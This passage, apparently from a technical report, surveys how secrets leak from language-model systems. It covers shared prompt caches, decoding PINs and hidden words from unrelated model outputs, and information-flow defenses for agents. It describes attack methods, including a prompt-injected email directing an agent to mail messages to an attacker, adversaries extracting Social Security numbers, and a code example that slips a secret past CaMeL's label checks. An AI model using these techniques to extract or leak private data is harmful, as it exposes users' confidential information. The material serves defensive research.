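| OpenRouter's own credentials | Cache hits in all reported counts | Faster replies, p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Cache hits in 4.8% of requests |
| OpenRouter with each customer's own provider key | No sharing detected | No sharing detected | No sharing detected |

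The 4.8% hit rate falls short of Fahey's general rule for detection by token counts, which required hits in more than half of the requests. But the prompts were random, so a hit on another account's text could hardly be a coincidence, and a single hit, as with a canary, would have been enough to show that the cache was shared.

OpenAI promises not to share prompt caches between organizations. This result doesn't contradict that promise, because both customers' requests arrived under OpenRouter's organization. The promise doesn't cover separate customers within one organization. A medical assistant that serves all its users through one provider account creates the same problem, even without a gateway.

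A customer who switches to their own key may also get different servers and routing, so Fahey's comparison does not isolate the cause. Sun and colleagues changed one component at a time. At one provider, the sharing stopped when the two customers used separate accounts, and also when they used the same account but their requests were labelled differently. None of the five open-source gateways they ran gave customers their own provider credentials by default, and all five exposed one customer's cache to another when the customers shared a credential.

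A study of prompt caching on OpenRouter in the summer of 2026 considered 28 heavily used models and found cache sharing between accounts for 12 of them. One model showed no sharing on the route tested, 11 gave inconclusive results, and the other four were not tested. Better configuration alone can't solve the problem for a large gateway. OpenAI separates caches by organization, and Anthropic separates them by workspace but allows an organization only 100 workspaces. A gateway that uses one Anthropic organization for more than 100 customers has to put some of them in the same cache.

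### What a clean audit leaves open

The strict threshold of 10⁻⁸ protects providers from false accusations, but it also makes real sharing easy to miss. If cached replies are always faster than uncached ones, but only one primed request in five reaches a server that holds the cached text, the lead will be about 20 points. With 250 timings per group, the audit will then usually find nothing. Fahey found a hit rate of 4.8% at OpenAI, far too low for the timing test to detect. The timing test also failed at Groq, with a p-value of 0.0017, although the token counts showed hits throughout.

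Gu and colleagues had a similar failure at DeepSeek, where the p-value was 0.75 even though the company's token counts confirmed that they had produced cache hits. Results can also depend on how often the first account sends the text. In the test of OpenAI's embedding model across organizations, the p-value was 0.41 after one priming request, 0.20 after five and about 10⁻¹⁹ after 25, so the researchers would have reported no global sharing if they had stopped at five. A likely explanation is that requests went to several servers with separate caches.

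Server load can also hide the signal. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that cached and uncached requests took almost equally long on busy servers, because most of that time was spent in the queue. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) measured this on a server with real users. The effect size, the difference between the average times divided by their spread, fell from 0.78 to 0.21 when two programs sent extra requests in the background. If the times followed a normal distribution, an effect of 0.78 would produce a lead of about 30 points, just enough for an audit with 250 timings per group. An effect of 0.21 would produce a lead of about 8 points, and the auditor would need roughly 2,600 timings per group to detect it. In another experiment, detection stayed slightly better than chance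 at every level of load, and Abu Bakar explicitly does not call congestion a defense. Auditors should test when the server is quiet, because an attacker can wait until then.

Token counts avoid most of this noise, but a count of zero may only mean that the server never stored the text. Sun and colleagues therefore used four requests. Account A sent a new text, account B sent the same text, A repeated it, and B sent something unrelated. If the accounts' caches are isolated, only A's repetition should produce a cache hit. If that request also missed, they called the test inconclusive, though a less careful audit might have counted it as isolation.

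If a test detects cache hits within one account, finding none between accounts supports an upper bound on the rate of sharing. Fahey saw no cache hits between accounts when he sent 250 pairs of requests directly to OpenAI, while his tests within one account did produce hits. By the 3/n rule, this puts the rate of sharing below about 1.2% for that model, route and period. To rule out sharing on every route, a verifier needs an argument from the cache's design.

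### The price of separate caches

The usual design gives each customer a separate section of the cache. Serving software such as vLLM divides a prompt into blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and stores each block under a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its tokens and the previous block's hash. To separate customers, the server mixes a secret value for each one, called a salt, into the first hash. This changes every later hash too, so two customers who send the same text never match each other's entries. The separation depends on the salt reaching every place where the system reads or writes the cache. Sun and colleagues found one gateway that kept the customer's identity when calling one provider but lost it when calling another.

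Separate caches can be expensive when different users' requests start with the same long text, as they do for agents with standard instructions. Gu and colleagues expected such overlap to be rare, so they expected separate caches to keep much of the saving. Sun and colleagues modelled the cost of 5,713 chat requests placed after public agent instructions, and complete separation cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as a shared cache. Sharing only the public instructions and adding the salt before the first private token raised the cost by 1.7% to 2.5%, but this requires someone to verify that the shared part contains nothing private.

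Other systems try to decide automatically what to share. CacheSolidarity lets a second customer reuse a cached opening once, then flags that opening and restricts further reuse. Pennas and colleagues report up to 70% more reuse of cached text and 30% shorter delays than with a separate cache for each user. *Mirage* (2026) keeps sharing the cache but disguises response times when it detects a pattern that looks like probing.

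Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, argue that such defenses cannot guarantee secrecy, because an observer may learn the answer from the first request. They measure leakage by the observer's advantage, which is the chance that the observer says "cached" when the text is cached minus the chance that the observer says it when the text isn't. The best achievable advantage equals the total variation distance, the quantity that ε limits. Against CacheSolidarity with its protection always on, they reached an advantage of about 0.98 on the first reuse. The flags also leaked information, because they changed how the server treated later requests.

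Delaying a cached reply until it looks uncached does not close the channel either. When the server skips work for one request, the requests waiting behind it finish earlier, and the observer may have sent some of them. Random delays on all replies make cached and uncached replies harder to tell apart. But on an idle server, the average delay had to be 9 to 16 times the time difference between them to reduce the observer's advantage to 0.1. This added 0.15 to 4.9 seconds to each reply.

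Sun and Xiao also prove a general limit on the benefit of sharing. Any benefit that customers can notice carries information about whether someone else sent the text. If k other accounts hold a text and the provider allows an advantage of at most ε, the average benefit to a customer within the usual rate limits is at most Rkε, where R is the range of the benefit's possible values. For example, if one other account holds the text, response times range from zero to one second, and ε is 0.01, sharing can speed up the average reply by at most 10 milliseconds. Addagada measured a speedup of 117 milliseconds for a cached opening.

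At ε = 0, customers gain nothing from each other's text. The provider can still save computation if it delivers every reply exactly when it would have arrived without sharing. But it can only estimate how long the skipped work would have taken, so it must add a safety margin to every step that might contain a cache hit. Under heavy load, these margins can take more time than the cache saves.

Sun and Xiao therefore recommend a separate salt for each group of people who trust one another, chosen by whichever layer of the system can distinguish the groups. For the medical assistant, that layer is the application, because the model provider sees one account and cannot tell which requests come from the patient and which from the employer.

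## A secret in the context window that the model is told not to reveal

Sometimes the medical assistant needs the letters while it writes to the employer, for example to propose a meeting that doesn't clash with an appointment. The letters must then be in the context window, and only an instruction such as "never mention the person's health" protects the diagnosis. As with any soft partition, the vendor can claim only that the diagnosis doesn't influence the message, and a message that never mentions the diagnosis doesn't prove that.

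### How an unstated secret affects the next word

Before a model chooses a token, it condenses the whole context into one list of numbers, the final state at the last position, and uses that list to compute the probability of every possible next token. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely lead to different final states. Exceptions require exact coincidences among the weights, which random initialization followed by ordinary training produces with probability zero. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, which found no two prompts with the same state. Replacing one diagnosis in the letters with another therefore changes the final state and, barring a further coincidence, the next-token probabilities, even where the next word is only "Dear".

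The theorem makes exact noninterference unrealistic for a secret in the context window, but it doesn't determine how large the change is. The total variation distance could be 0.3 or one in a billion, and it can only be found by measuring it.

Early studies used prompts that did not tell the model to keep anything secret. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) found that next-token probabilities contain a surprising amount of information about the preceding text, and that even the text output alone reveals something about the prompt. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) measured how irrelevant details in a prompt influence the output. For example, a model told that a person likes yellow is more likely to say that the person drives a school bus. They called this semantic leakage and found it in all 13 models they tested. Three studies from 2026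 added an instruction to keep the detail secret.

### A secret word and two stories

In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (May 2026), Holtzman and West gave seven models a secret word, such as "violin", "patience" or "invoice", and told them not to mention it or hint at it. Each model then wrote a short story on any subject. The secret word never appeared in a story. A guesser, by default the same model in a new session, then read two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one written with a given word. Random guessing would succeed 50% of the time. Some guessers strongly tended to pick the first story, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders.

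They repeated the test with a stronger instruction, which told the writer to avoid any theme, image or wording associated with the secret. The table shows how often the guesser picked the right story.

| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
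| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

Many of the traces are easy to see. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens. Given up to 20 guesses to name the word itself, the guesser succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts with Opus, but only once each with GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.

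A score far below 50% in the right-hand column is also a leak, even though it looks like better secrecy. When Opus was told to avoid everything associated with "patience", it wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives at over 90 miles an hour, so a guesser looking for patience picks the other story. Anyone who knows that GPT-5.4 avoids its secret in this way can reverse the guesser's answers and be right 91% of the time. An observer can learn whether a model's stories hint at the secret or avoid it by testing the model with words of their own. Telling the guesser to look for conspicuous absences was less effective. It raised the score to 60% for Opus and 70% for Grok 4, but the scores for the other four models in this test stayed below 50%.

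Sonnet's stories show why one output is not enough to detect avoidance. Under the stronger instruction, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those it wrote when the secret was "violin" or "copper". When the secret was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. Nothing in the hospital story suggests the secret, but the story stands out when compared with the other 14.

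The percentages are less precise than they look because each model's 420 judgments in the main test come from only 15 stories, one per word, compared in all 105 possible pairs. Each story affects 56 judgments, so the judgments are not independent, and the very small p-values in the paper overstate the certainty. Two replications provide better evidence, one using 15 nouns drawn from a frequency list and the other using 15 nouns chosen by each model. In these, Llama, Opus, DeepSeek and Sonnet scored between 60% and 78%, while GPT-5.4 again fell below chance, at 41% and 33%.

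Opus identified the right DeepSeek story 87% of the time, more often than DeepSeek did, so the guesser was not merely recognizing its own habits. Leakage also grew with model size. The Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights showed none, while accuracy reached 84% for the 70-billion version. In the Gemma 3 family, accuracy rose from 59% at 4 billion weights to 83% or 84% at 12 and 27 billion. Since models normally judged their own stories, some of this growth may have occurred because larger models are better at detecting the secret, rather than because their stories reveal more.

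When the models wrote short jokes, accuracy was close to chance, between 46% and 55%. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. For the other four, it told a joke about a library, which it also told in all 15 runs without a secret word. An observer could not tell from the atoms joke which of those 11 words Opus held, but might have been able to tell that it held one. The system prompts in the runs without a secret word also differed in other ways, so the secret may not explain the change of joke. Still, a verifier who tested only whether observers can tell two secrets apart would have missed this difference.

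Five-paragraph essays were almost as long as the stories, but only Llama's essays clearly leaked the secret. Length therefore matters less than how many choices the task leaves to the model. An email about a meeting time leaves few, so a single email may reveal very little about the diagnosis, but an assistant writes many emails, and together they may reveal more.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose a model holds a secret digit, and an observer knows only that it is 3 or 7, with equal probability. The observer repeatedly asks for a random digit, each time in a new conversation. The model tends to avoid its secret. If the secret is 7, it answers "7" in 4% of conversations and "3" in 12%. If the secret is 3, the rates are swapped. Each other digit appears at the same rate in both cases.

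A reply of "3" is three times as likely if the secret is 7, so it multiplies the odds in favor of 7 by three. A reply of "7" divides those odds by three, and any other digit leaves them unchanged. Most replies therefore contain no evidence at all, and the best guess after one reply is right only 54% of the time. If the secret is 7, fifty replies will contain about six 3s and two 7s on average, and the odds become

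3⁶ / 3² = 81 to 1

in favor of 7. Actual counts vary, but an observer who always chooses the likelier secret after 50 replies will be right about 93% of the time.

The same method works for any number of candidates. For each candidate s, the observer multiplies the probabilities that the replies y₁ to y_k would have had if s were the secret:

L(s) = P(y₁ | s) × P(y₂ | s) × … × P(y_k | s)

If all candidates were equally likely initially, the best guess is the one with the largest L(s). More candidates require more evidence. In the example, a reply provides 0.127 bits on average, and singling out one of 10,000 PINs takes 13.3 bits, or roughly 105 replies. Long replies can provide much more, because every token contributes another factor to L(s). Nazir and Morris (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, reconstructed hidden prompts from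 the model's probabilities at successive tokens. Using 32 tokens instead of 16 raised recovery by 5 to 27 percentage points.

To use this method, the observer needs P(y | s), the probability of each reply given each possible secret. An outsider can estimate it by giving the same model many invented secrets and studying the replies. Someone with the weights can compute it directly.

### Numbers that commercial models refuse to state

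In a paper dated November 2, 2026, Fairoze and colleagues define leakage from an outsider's perspective, using a game in which an adversary guesses a yes-or-no fact about a hidden context, such as whether it mentions a pregnancy. Before the game, the adversary may query the same public model with contexts of their own, where they know the answer, to learn which replies go with "yes" and which with "no". A challenger then draws the hidden context at random. The adversary sends k permitted prompts, reads the replies and guesses the answer that gives those replies the larger product of probabilities.

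For numeric secrets, the researchers asked one question per digit, each with ten possible answers. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 nano, and Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. For each model and length of secret, they drew 1,000 random numbers and collected ten replies to each of 18 harmless requests, ranging from lists of random numbers to recipes. They trained decoders on most of the secrets and tested the decoders on the rest. The adaptive procedure that recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus used 50,000 secrets.

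The decoders recovered all one-digit secrets from six of the eight models, and all two-digit secrets from Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For eight-digit secrets, they recovered at most 41% of individual digits, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 10% by chance. The first digit was much easier to recover than the later ones. The decoders also recovered one-digit secrets with 99% accuracy from Grok 4.1 Fast, one of the two models whose four-digit secrets they could not recover. Passing a test with long secrets therefore doesn't show that a model can hide short ones.

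These are best cases, selected from many combinations of request, decoder and number of replies. Requests for lists of numbers as long as the secret leaked most. Creative and conversational prompts leaked almost nothing about two-digit secrets. The decoders also rely on the adversary knowing how many digits the secret has. Every number is equally likely to be the secret, which isn't true of a PIN that somebody chose from a date.

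Two controls support the claim that the decoders read the secret rather than a quirk of the data. When the researchers trained the same decoders with shuffled labels, the decoders' advantage over chance was at most 0.02. The researchers also placed other, unprotected numbers of the same length in the context. A decoder recovered two-digit protected numbers from Gemini 3.1 Pro at least about 54% of the time, while its accuracy on the unprotected numbers never exceeded the 1% chance rate.

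In another test, Fairoze and colleagues used 178 requests from real users and deleted every digit from the replies before decoding them. A decoder that used the meaning of the remaining text identified Opus's secret digit in 61% of 80 test cases, compared with 10% by chance. For GPT-5.4, a decoder that used features based on reply length reached 41%. GPT-5.4 nano also leaked a little, with a best result of 26%. A filter that removes numbers from the text would not have prevented these leaks.

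An auditor could afford this kind of test. At August 2026 prices, the 200,000 queries needed to train the adaptive four-digit decoder would cost about $5,000 for Opus and $120 for GPT-5.4 nano. The trained decoder then works against every deployment of the same model, and often still works when the wording of the secrecy instruction changes. The low cost and reusability help attackers too. Fairoze and colleagues also studied active adversaries, who manipulate the model into hiding the secret in harmless-looking text. These adversaries recovered complete Social Security numbers from agents built on Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

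### What a judge that reads the text misses

Most privacy benchmarks use a judge model to check the output for the secret. Fairoze and colleagues compared such a judge with a trained decoder. They gave Opus random subsets of 15 memories about one fictional person from CIMemories, then had it do the benchmark's usual writing tasks. The decoder and the judge each had to predict whether a given memory had been in the context.

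The decoder output "yes" in 64% of cases with the memory and 32% of cases without it. The difference, 0.319, is its advantage over chance. If each memory is present half the time, the decoder is right in 66% of cases. The judge, which checked for explicit repetition, output "yes" in 8.2% of cases with the memory and 2.4% of cases without it, an advantage of only 0.058.

Part of this gap arises because the judge is much less likely to answer "yes" overall. When the researchers matched the decoder to the judge's false alarm rate of 2.4%, it detected 14.0% of the memories that were present, still 1.7 times as many as the judge. In one case, Opus wrote an email to a performance review committee about a change in productivity. The decoder correctly identified that the context included a memory of reading two books about adoption, although the email did not mention adoption.

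The experiment covers one person's profile, and the decoder detected only whether a memory was present. To read the content of an unknown memory, an observer would have to choose among far more possibilities. Fairoze and colleagues did not test open-ended secrets such as an unlisted diagnosis. But the result shows that a clean report from a text-reading judge cannot verify noninterference. Such a report supports the narrower claim that the output did not repeat the secret in a form the judge recognized.

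### PINs in lists of random numbers

In November 2026, *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* reported what an observer with the weights can do. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B a four-digit password, told it not to reveal the password and asked for ten random even numbers. The observer puts each candidate PIN into the same prompt and computes how probable the observed list would have been. For a list of T tokens, the candidate's score is the average log-probability per token:

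ℓ(y; s) = (1/T) Σ_t log P(y_t | prompt with s, earlier tokens)

The observer then adds the scores from all lists and picks the PIN with the highest total. This is the likelihood calculation in logarithmic form, except that the average gives every list the same weight regardless of its length.

In the simplest test, the observer had to identify which of five prompts the model had received. Four contained different PINs and one contained no password. With a single list, the observer was right 77% of the time, against 20% by chance. To rule out simple copying, the researchers discarded every list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in one digit, and accuracy stayed above 73%.

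They searched all 10,000 PINs using only such filtered lists. On 12 PINs set aside for choosing the method, one to three lists never produced the right answer, and 20 lists did half the time. The researchers then fixed the method and tested it once on 50 new PINs, using about 20 lists for each. It ranked the right PIN first in 24 cases and among the top five in 36, which matters if a login page allows five attempts. With only 50 PINs, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of correct first guesses runs from 35% to 61%.

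Stricter instructions reduced the leak but did not stop it. In a repeat of the five-way test, accuracy was 79.2% with the default instruction, 60.0% when the model was told not to let the password affect the numbers, and 50.4% when it was told to act as if no password existed. Warning the model that someone would audit the output for leakage lowered accuracy the most, to 44.0%, which is still more than twice the chance rate. Accuracy fell to chance only when the researchers asked for numbers between 1 and 10. The model then wrote nearly the same list every time, so, as with the short jokes, the output varied too little to reveal the secret.

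The attack's success depends heavily on the model. In small trials with six PINs each, the same search recovered one PIN from Phi-3.5-Mini and none from OLMo-2-7B. The observer must also use the right model for scoring, since Phi and OLMo were much worse than Qwen at reading Qwen's lists. The result therefore applies to openly available models whose prompt the observer knows at least approximately. A customer of a closed commercial model can't compute these scores and would have to train a decoder on the model's text.

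The researchers also looked for the PIN inside Qwen3-8B with linear probes, classifiers that calculate a weighted sum of the model's activations. They trained the probes on 90 PINs and tested them on 30 others. As the model wrote the first token of its list, the best probe identified the first digit correctly 97.8% of the time, and the best results for the four positions averaged about 80%. A probe trained on activations from prompts without a password scored 4.2%, and one trained with shuffled labels scored 13.5%.

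To test whether the model used these digits, the researchers altered its activations along directions associated with a PIN. In the most extreme case, this raised detection by 80 percentage points, but the average effect across all PINs, layers and strengths was close to zero. So the evidence that the digits influenced the model comes mainly from the lists.

### Does avoiding the secret cause the leak?

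Fairoze and colleagues propose an explanation they call suppression. A model that avoids a number must give its probability to other numbers, and a decoder can learn to notice the gap. They measure it as

1 − P(secret) / P(uniform)

where P(secret) is the share of the model's numbers that equal the secret, and P(uniform) is the share expected if all numbers of that length were equally likely. For two-digit secrets, P(uniform) is 1%. Opus scored 0.63, which means that only about 0.37% of its two-digit numbers matched the secret.

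Across the eight models, suppression and leakage had a rank correlation of 0.95. In the control with several numbers in one context, models generally avoided only the protected number, and only that number was recoverable, which also fits the explanation. Leakage also varied with the wording of the instruction. The decoder read 64% of Opus's digits correctly under a long formal confidentiality policy, 43% under the default instruction, and 5% when the prompt merely said to keep the number private.

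The correlation comes mostly from the gap between leaky and resistant models. Among the three models the analysis counts as leaky, it falls to 0.50, which is no evidence of a relationship with only three points. GPT-5.4 suppressed its secrets more than Opus did but leaked less. The test of different wordings also has a weakness, because the researchers trained the decoder only on replies to the default instruction and tested it on ten secrets. The decoder's failure under the short instruction may mean that the leak took another form. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording.

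Suppression also doesn't explain the leakage in the stories. When Holtzman and West gave the models a word without asking them to hide it, the guesser was right 97% to 100% of the time for Llama, DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4. Telling these models not to reveal the word lowered that rate, so their leakage came mainly from ordinary association. Opus stayed at 78% with or without the instruction. Stricter instructions also lowered detection in Qwen3-8B. Avoidance is thus a plausible cause of the leaks in commercial models' numbers and in stories that steer away from a theme, but not of all leakage from the context window.

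*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) similarly found that telling a model not to mention something can make it more accessible to the model, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one. It traced part of this effect to a few attention components in the middle layers that amplify the forbidden word, while early layers suppress it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) tested three small open models and found that probes could still read forbidden concepts from their activations. The models' text also stayed closer in meaning to a forbidden concept than text from prompts that never mentioned it. But in Llama-3.1-8B, a prohibition drew slightly less attention to the concept's words on average than a plain mention did. These results support the view that a prohibition hides a concept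 without removing it, but not that it generally makes the concept stronger.

### What filters, decoys and noise achieve

An output filter that blocks every reply containing the secret prevents open disclosure. If the secret is a number, however, its absence from the output can reveal it, just as when the model itself suppresses the number. Suppose a model produces random two-digit numbers, and a filter discards any list that contains the secret one. After 1,000 published numbers, the other 99 will almost certainly all have appeared, leaving only the secret missing. For a four-digit PIN, an observer would need more than 100,000 numbers, so a larger set of possible secrets gives some protection.

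Fairoze and colleagues suggest training models to produce a protected number exactly as often as any other number. This could work for a small, well-defined set of secrets, but nobody can list all the phrases whose frequency might depend on a diagnosis.

A decoy gives the model something else to write about. Holtzman and West told models to focus on a second word and to mention neither it nor the secret. With Llama 4, a guesser could match the decoy to its story 71% of the time, while accuracy for the real secret fell to 51%. Accuracy for the real secret fell by 16 to 19 points for DeepSeek and Opus, and for Sonnet the decoy didn't redirect the leakage. When the guesser had to name a word, it found the real secret in 12 of 75 attempts and the decoy in 9, but never both. The experiment always paired a secret with the same decoy. A real system would have to choose decoys at random, because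 with fixed pairs, anyone who knew them could infer the secret from the decoy.

Added noise can blur the probabilities that an observer relies on. The PIN experiments tested this by adding random amounts to Qwen's scores for 22 numeric tokens before it chose each token. The search recovered four of six PINs without noise, one with moderate noise, and none with strong noise. But the runs without noise used 16-bit weights and the noisy ones used 8-bit weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. The noise did modest harm to ordinary text. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 8.3 to 8.8 with moderate noise and 10.3 with strong noise. Adding noise to every token's score raised it to 19 and 252, and the higher figure indicates useless output. Targeted noise does much less harm, but the developer has to know which tokens carry the leak.

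*DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) offers a formal limit that also covers free text. For every token, the software runs the model once with the sensitive words and once with blanks in their place. It then mixes the two sets of probabilities, limiting the weight of the first so that the mixture stays within a fixed distance of the second. In the test, Qwen 2.5 7B paraphrased court judgments. An attacker who saw the paraphrase and the original without the sensitive words then tried to pick the missing names, dates or codes from five options.

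When the researchers only told the model to protect privacy, the attacker guessed correctly 62.7% of the time, against 20% by chance. This figure includes any paraphrases that still stated the detail openly. The attacker guessed correctly 26% to 29% of the time with *DP-Fusion*, and 27.7% of the time when the sensitive words were redacted. Redaction didn't bring the rate down to 20%, possibly because the surrounding text still contains clues. A judge model preferred the *DP-Fusion* paraphrases to those made from redacted text between 45% and 56% of the time, so in this test the method offered little practical gain over deleting the words.

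The formal guarantee is also much weaker than these success rates suggest. It limits how many times more likely an output can be with the sensitive words than without them, apart from a small allowance for failure. At the settings that kept the text readable, the limit for a whole document was at least e¹⁶, or almost nine million. A limit that high allows an observer to learn practically everything about the sensitive words. The low success rates therefore apply only to the attacks that Thareja and colleagues tried and do not put an upper bound on leakage. The guarantee also covers only words marked as sensitive, and each separately protected group of words requires another run of the model for every token. *DP-MIND* (2026) adds that existing methods of this kind do not systematically address the cost and loss of quality in contexts of a million tokens.

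All of these defenses act on the text, but an agent that uses the web also reveals information through its actions. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) inferred private context from the pages that agents chose to open, even though the agents sent nothing sensitive. For an agent with such tools, y has to include its actions as well as its text.

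## Agents whose software tracks where data may flow

A language model can only propose a tool call. Ordinary software decides whether to carry it out and can block it for reasons that don't depend on the model's behavior. The medical assistant could therefore work with the letters in its context window while the software stops anything based on them from reaching the employer.

The simplest control of this kind is tool scoping, a list of the tools, files and accounts that an agent may use. An assistant with no access to the company's chat system can't post a diagnosis there. But this assistant has to read the clinic's letters and send mail to the employer, so the list permits both, and nothing in it prevents the assistant from reading a letter and then mailing the contents to the employer. The list can restrict access to a file, but once the model has read the file, its contents are text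 in the context window, and permission to send mail covers any text.

A list of installed extensions is even less informative. OpenClaw and similar agents use skills, which are text files that describe how to do a task. Pirch and colleagues point out that the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the context.

Some products ask the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code approved roughly 93% of such requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but Anthropic also observed that users paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them.

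### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control labels each piece of data and keeps the label attached through every later step. Dorothy Denning set out the theory in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the two kinds of label that agent systems mostly use. A confidentiality label separates secret data from public data or lists the people who may read it. An integrity label records whether the data comes from a trusted source.

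Suppose the software labels the clinic's letters as readable by the person and the doctor, and the employer's emails as readable by the person and the employer. When the agent combines data with reader lists R₁ and R₂, the result gets the list

R = R₁ ∩ R₂

and the lower of the two trust levels. Only the person is on both lists, so only the person may read a draft reply based on both the letters and the emails.

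The model's output needs a label too. Any part of the context can affect any word the model writes, as shown by the decoders that read secret digits from unrelated replies. The software therefore gives each output the combined label of everything in the context, without trying to judge which parts the model used.

Before each outgoing action, the software checks that every recipient is on the message's reader list. The employer isn't on the draft's list, so the software blocks the draft. This check covers recipients outside the conversation, whom Liu's audience rule misses because it checks only the conversation's participants.

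The trust level helps defend against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in data the agent reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email that tells the agent to send the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. The email is untrusted, so any context that contains it is also untrusted. The software refuses consequential actions, such as sending mail outside the company, when the context is untrusted.

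The check has to account for what the action will read. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider in a single call. Before the call, the context contains nothing confidential, so a check of its current label would let the call through. The paper's software first computes the label the context would have after the read and checks the recipient against that. It checks the label again when the tool returns its result, in case the result differs from what the tool's description suggested.

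One label for a whole action can also be too coarse. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) requires separate authorization for each field of a tool call. For example, an error log written by outsiders is allowed to determine which file the agent opens, but not which tool it uses or whether a manager has approved the change. The system tracks what influenced each choice as well as where the text came from, because an attacker's text can cause the agent to pick a tool whose name comes from a trusted list.

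Labels only become more restrictive when combined, so after reading one letter, the assistant couldn't even send the employer "Thanks, see you Monday". Practical systems therefore need declassification, a deliberate exception that lets specified information out despite its label. For example, trusted code might reduce the letters and the calendar to a list of free afternoons, which the employer may see. The equivalent for integrity labels is endorsement, which treats untrusted data as trusted. Santos-Grueiro keeps such exceptions narrow by having trusted code check a single value, such as a file path or a time interval, and approve it for one field only.

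Each exception changes the claim a verifier can test. Here, the free afternoons now count as permitted input. A verifier has to read both the labels and the exceptions to know what the system withholds.

### One model plans, another reads

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, which divides an agent's work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never processes untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, processes that text and returns values.

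Suppose the person asks the assistant to accept the meeting time in the employer's latest email. The planning model writes a short program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the time, adds it to the calendar and sends a confirmation. The planning model refers to the email only by a variable name. A hidden instruction in the email could make the quarantined model return the wrong time, but it couldn't add a step to the program.

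This arrangement limits the planning model, which can't base its next step on text it can't see. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The plan depends on what the tasks are. Their system, FIDES, lets the quarantined model answer questions about hidden data in a fixed format, such as yes or no, and the planning model can act on the answer.

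A plan can also let the untrusted text control what the agent does. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports an example from CaMeL, the system presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). When asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, CaMeL's planning model wrote a program with a branch for every available tool. Whoever wrote the file could then choose which tools to use, even though the planning model never saw the file. CaMeL's label checks were switched off, so the separation of models was the only protection.

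The separation mainly protects the plan from outsiders. It doesn't stop a diagnosis from leaking if the plan itself sends the letters to the wrong person. CaMeL and FIDES therefore combine it with labels. Garby and colleagues' system, LLMbda, is a small programming language for agents that relies mainly on labels and lets a program set up the separation itself.

| System | What controls the order of steps | Formal guarantee | Main gap |
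|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | A program that the planning model writes | None comparable to a noninterference theorem | Flows that its label tracking misses |
| FIDES | One fixed agent loop | A theorem for that loop, limited to explicit secrecy for confidential data | Information revealed by the agent's choices |
| LLMbda | Any program in its language, including code the model writes | Noninterference for every such program | Whether a run finishes |

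Explicit secrecy covers data that the agent copies into a message or uses to compute its contents, but not data that only determines which of two harmless messages it sends. For example, a program might propose a meeting on Friday if the letters mention chemotherapy and on Thursday if they don't. Neither day is taken from the letters, but an employer who knows the program can tell from the day whether they mention chemotherapy.

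Costa and colleagues argue that this weaker property is enough to stop most practical prompt injections. They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped all the attacks, though Garby and colleagues note that the evaluation excluded two injections as outside those policies' scope. Attacks succeeded against every design, including FIDES, when the checks were off. With the checks on, OpenAI's o1 model completed 16% more tasks under FIDES than under a basic planner.

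### Two leaks in CaMeL

CaMeL runs the planning model's program in an interpreter, software that executes the program step by step and updates the labels as it goes. Garby and colleagues found two ways to get a secret past it. They illustrate them with a bank balance, but the same program works for the letters:

```
a = true
b = true
if letters_mention_cancer: a = false
if a: b = false
if b: send_email(employer, "Hello")
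```

The email contains nothing secret, so CaMeL lets it through if the decision to send it is labeled public. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. If the program skips the branch, the variable's label doesn't change.

| Step | The letters mention cancer | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| `if letters_mention_cancer: a = false` | a becomes false and secret | Skipped, a stays true and public |
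| `if a: b = false` | Skipped, b stays true and public | b becomes false and stays public |
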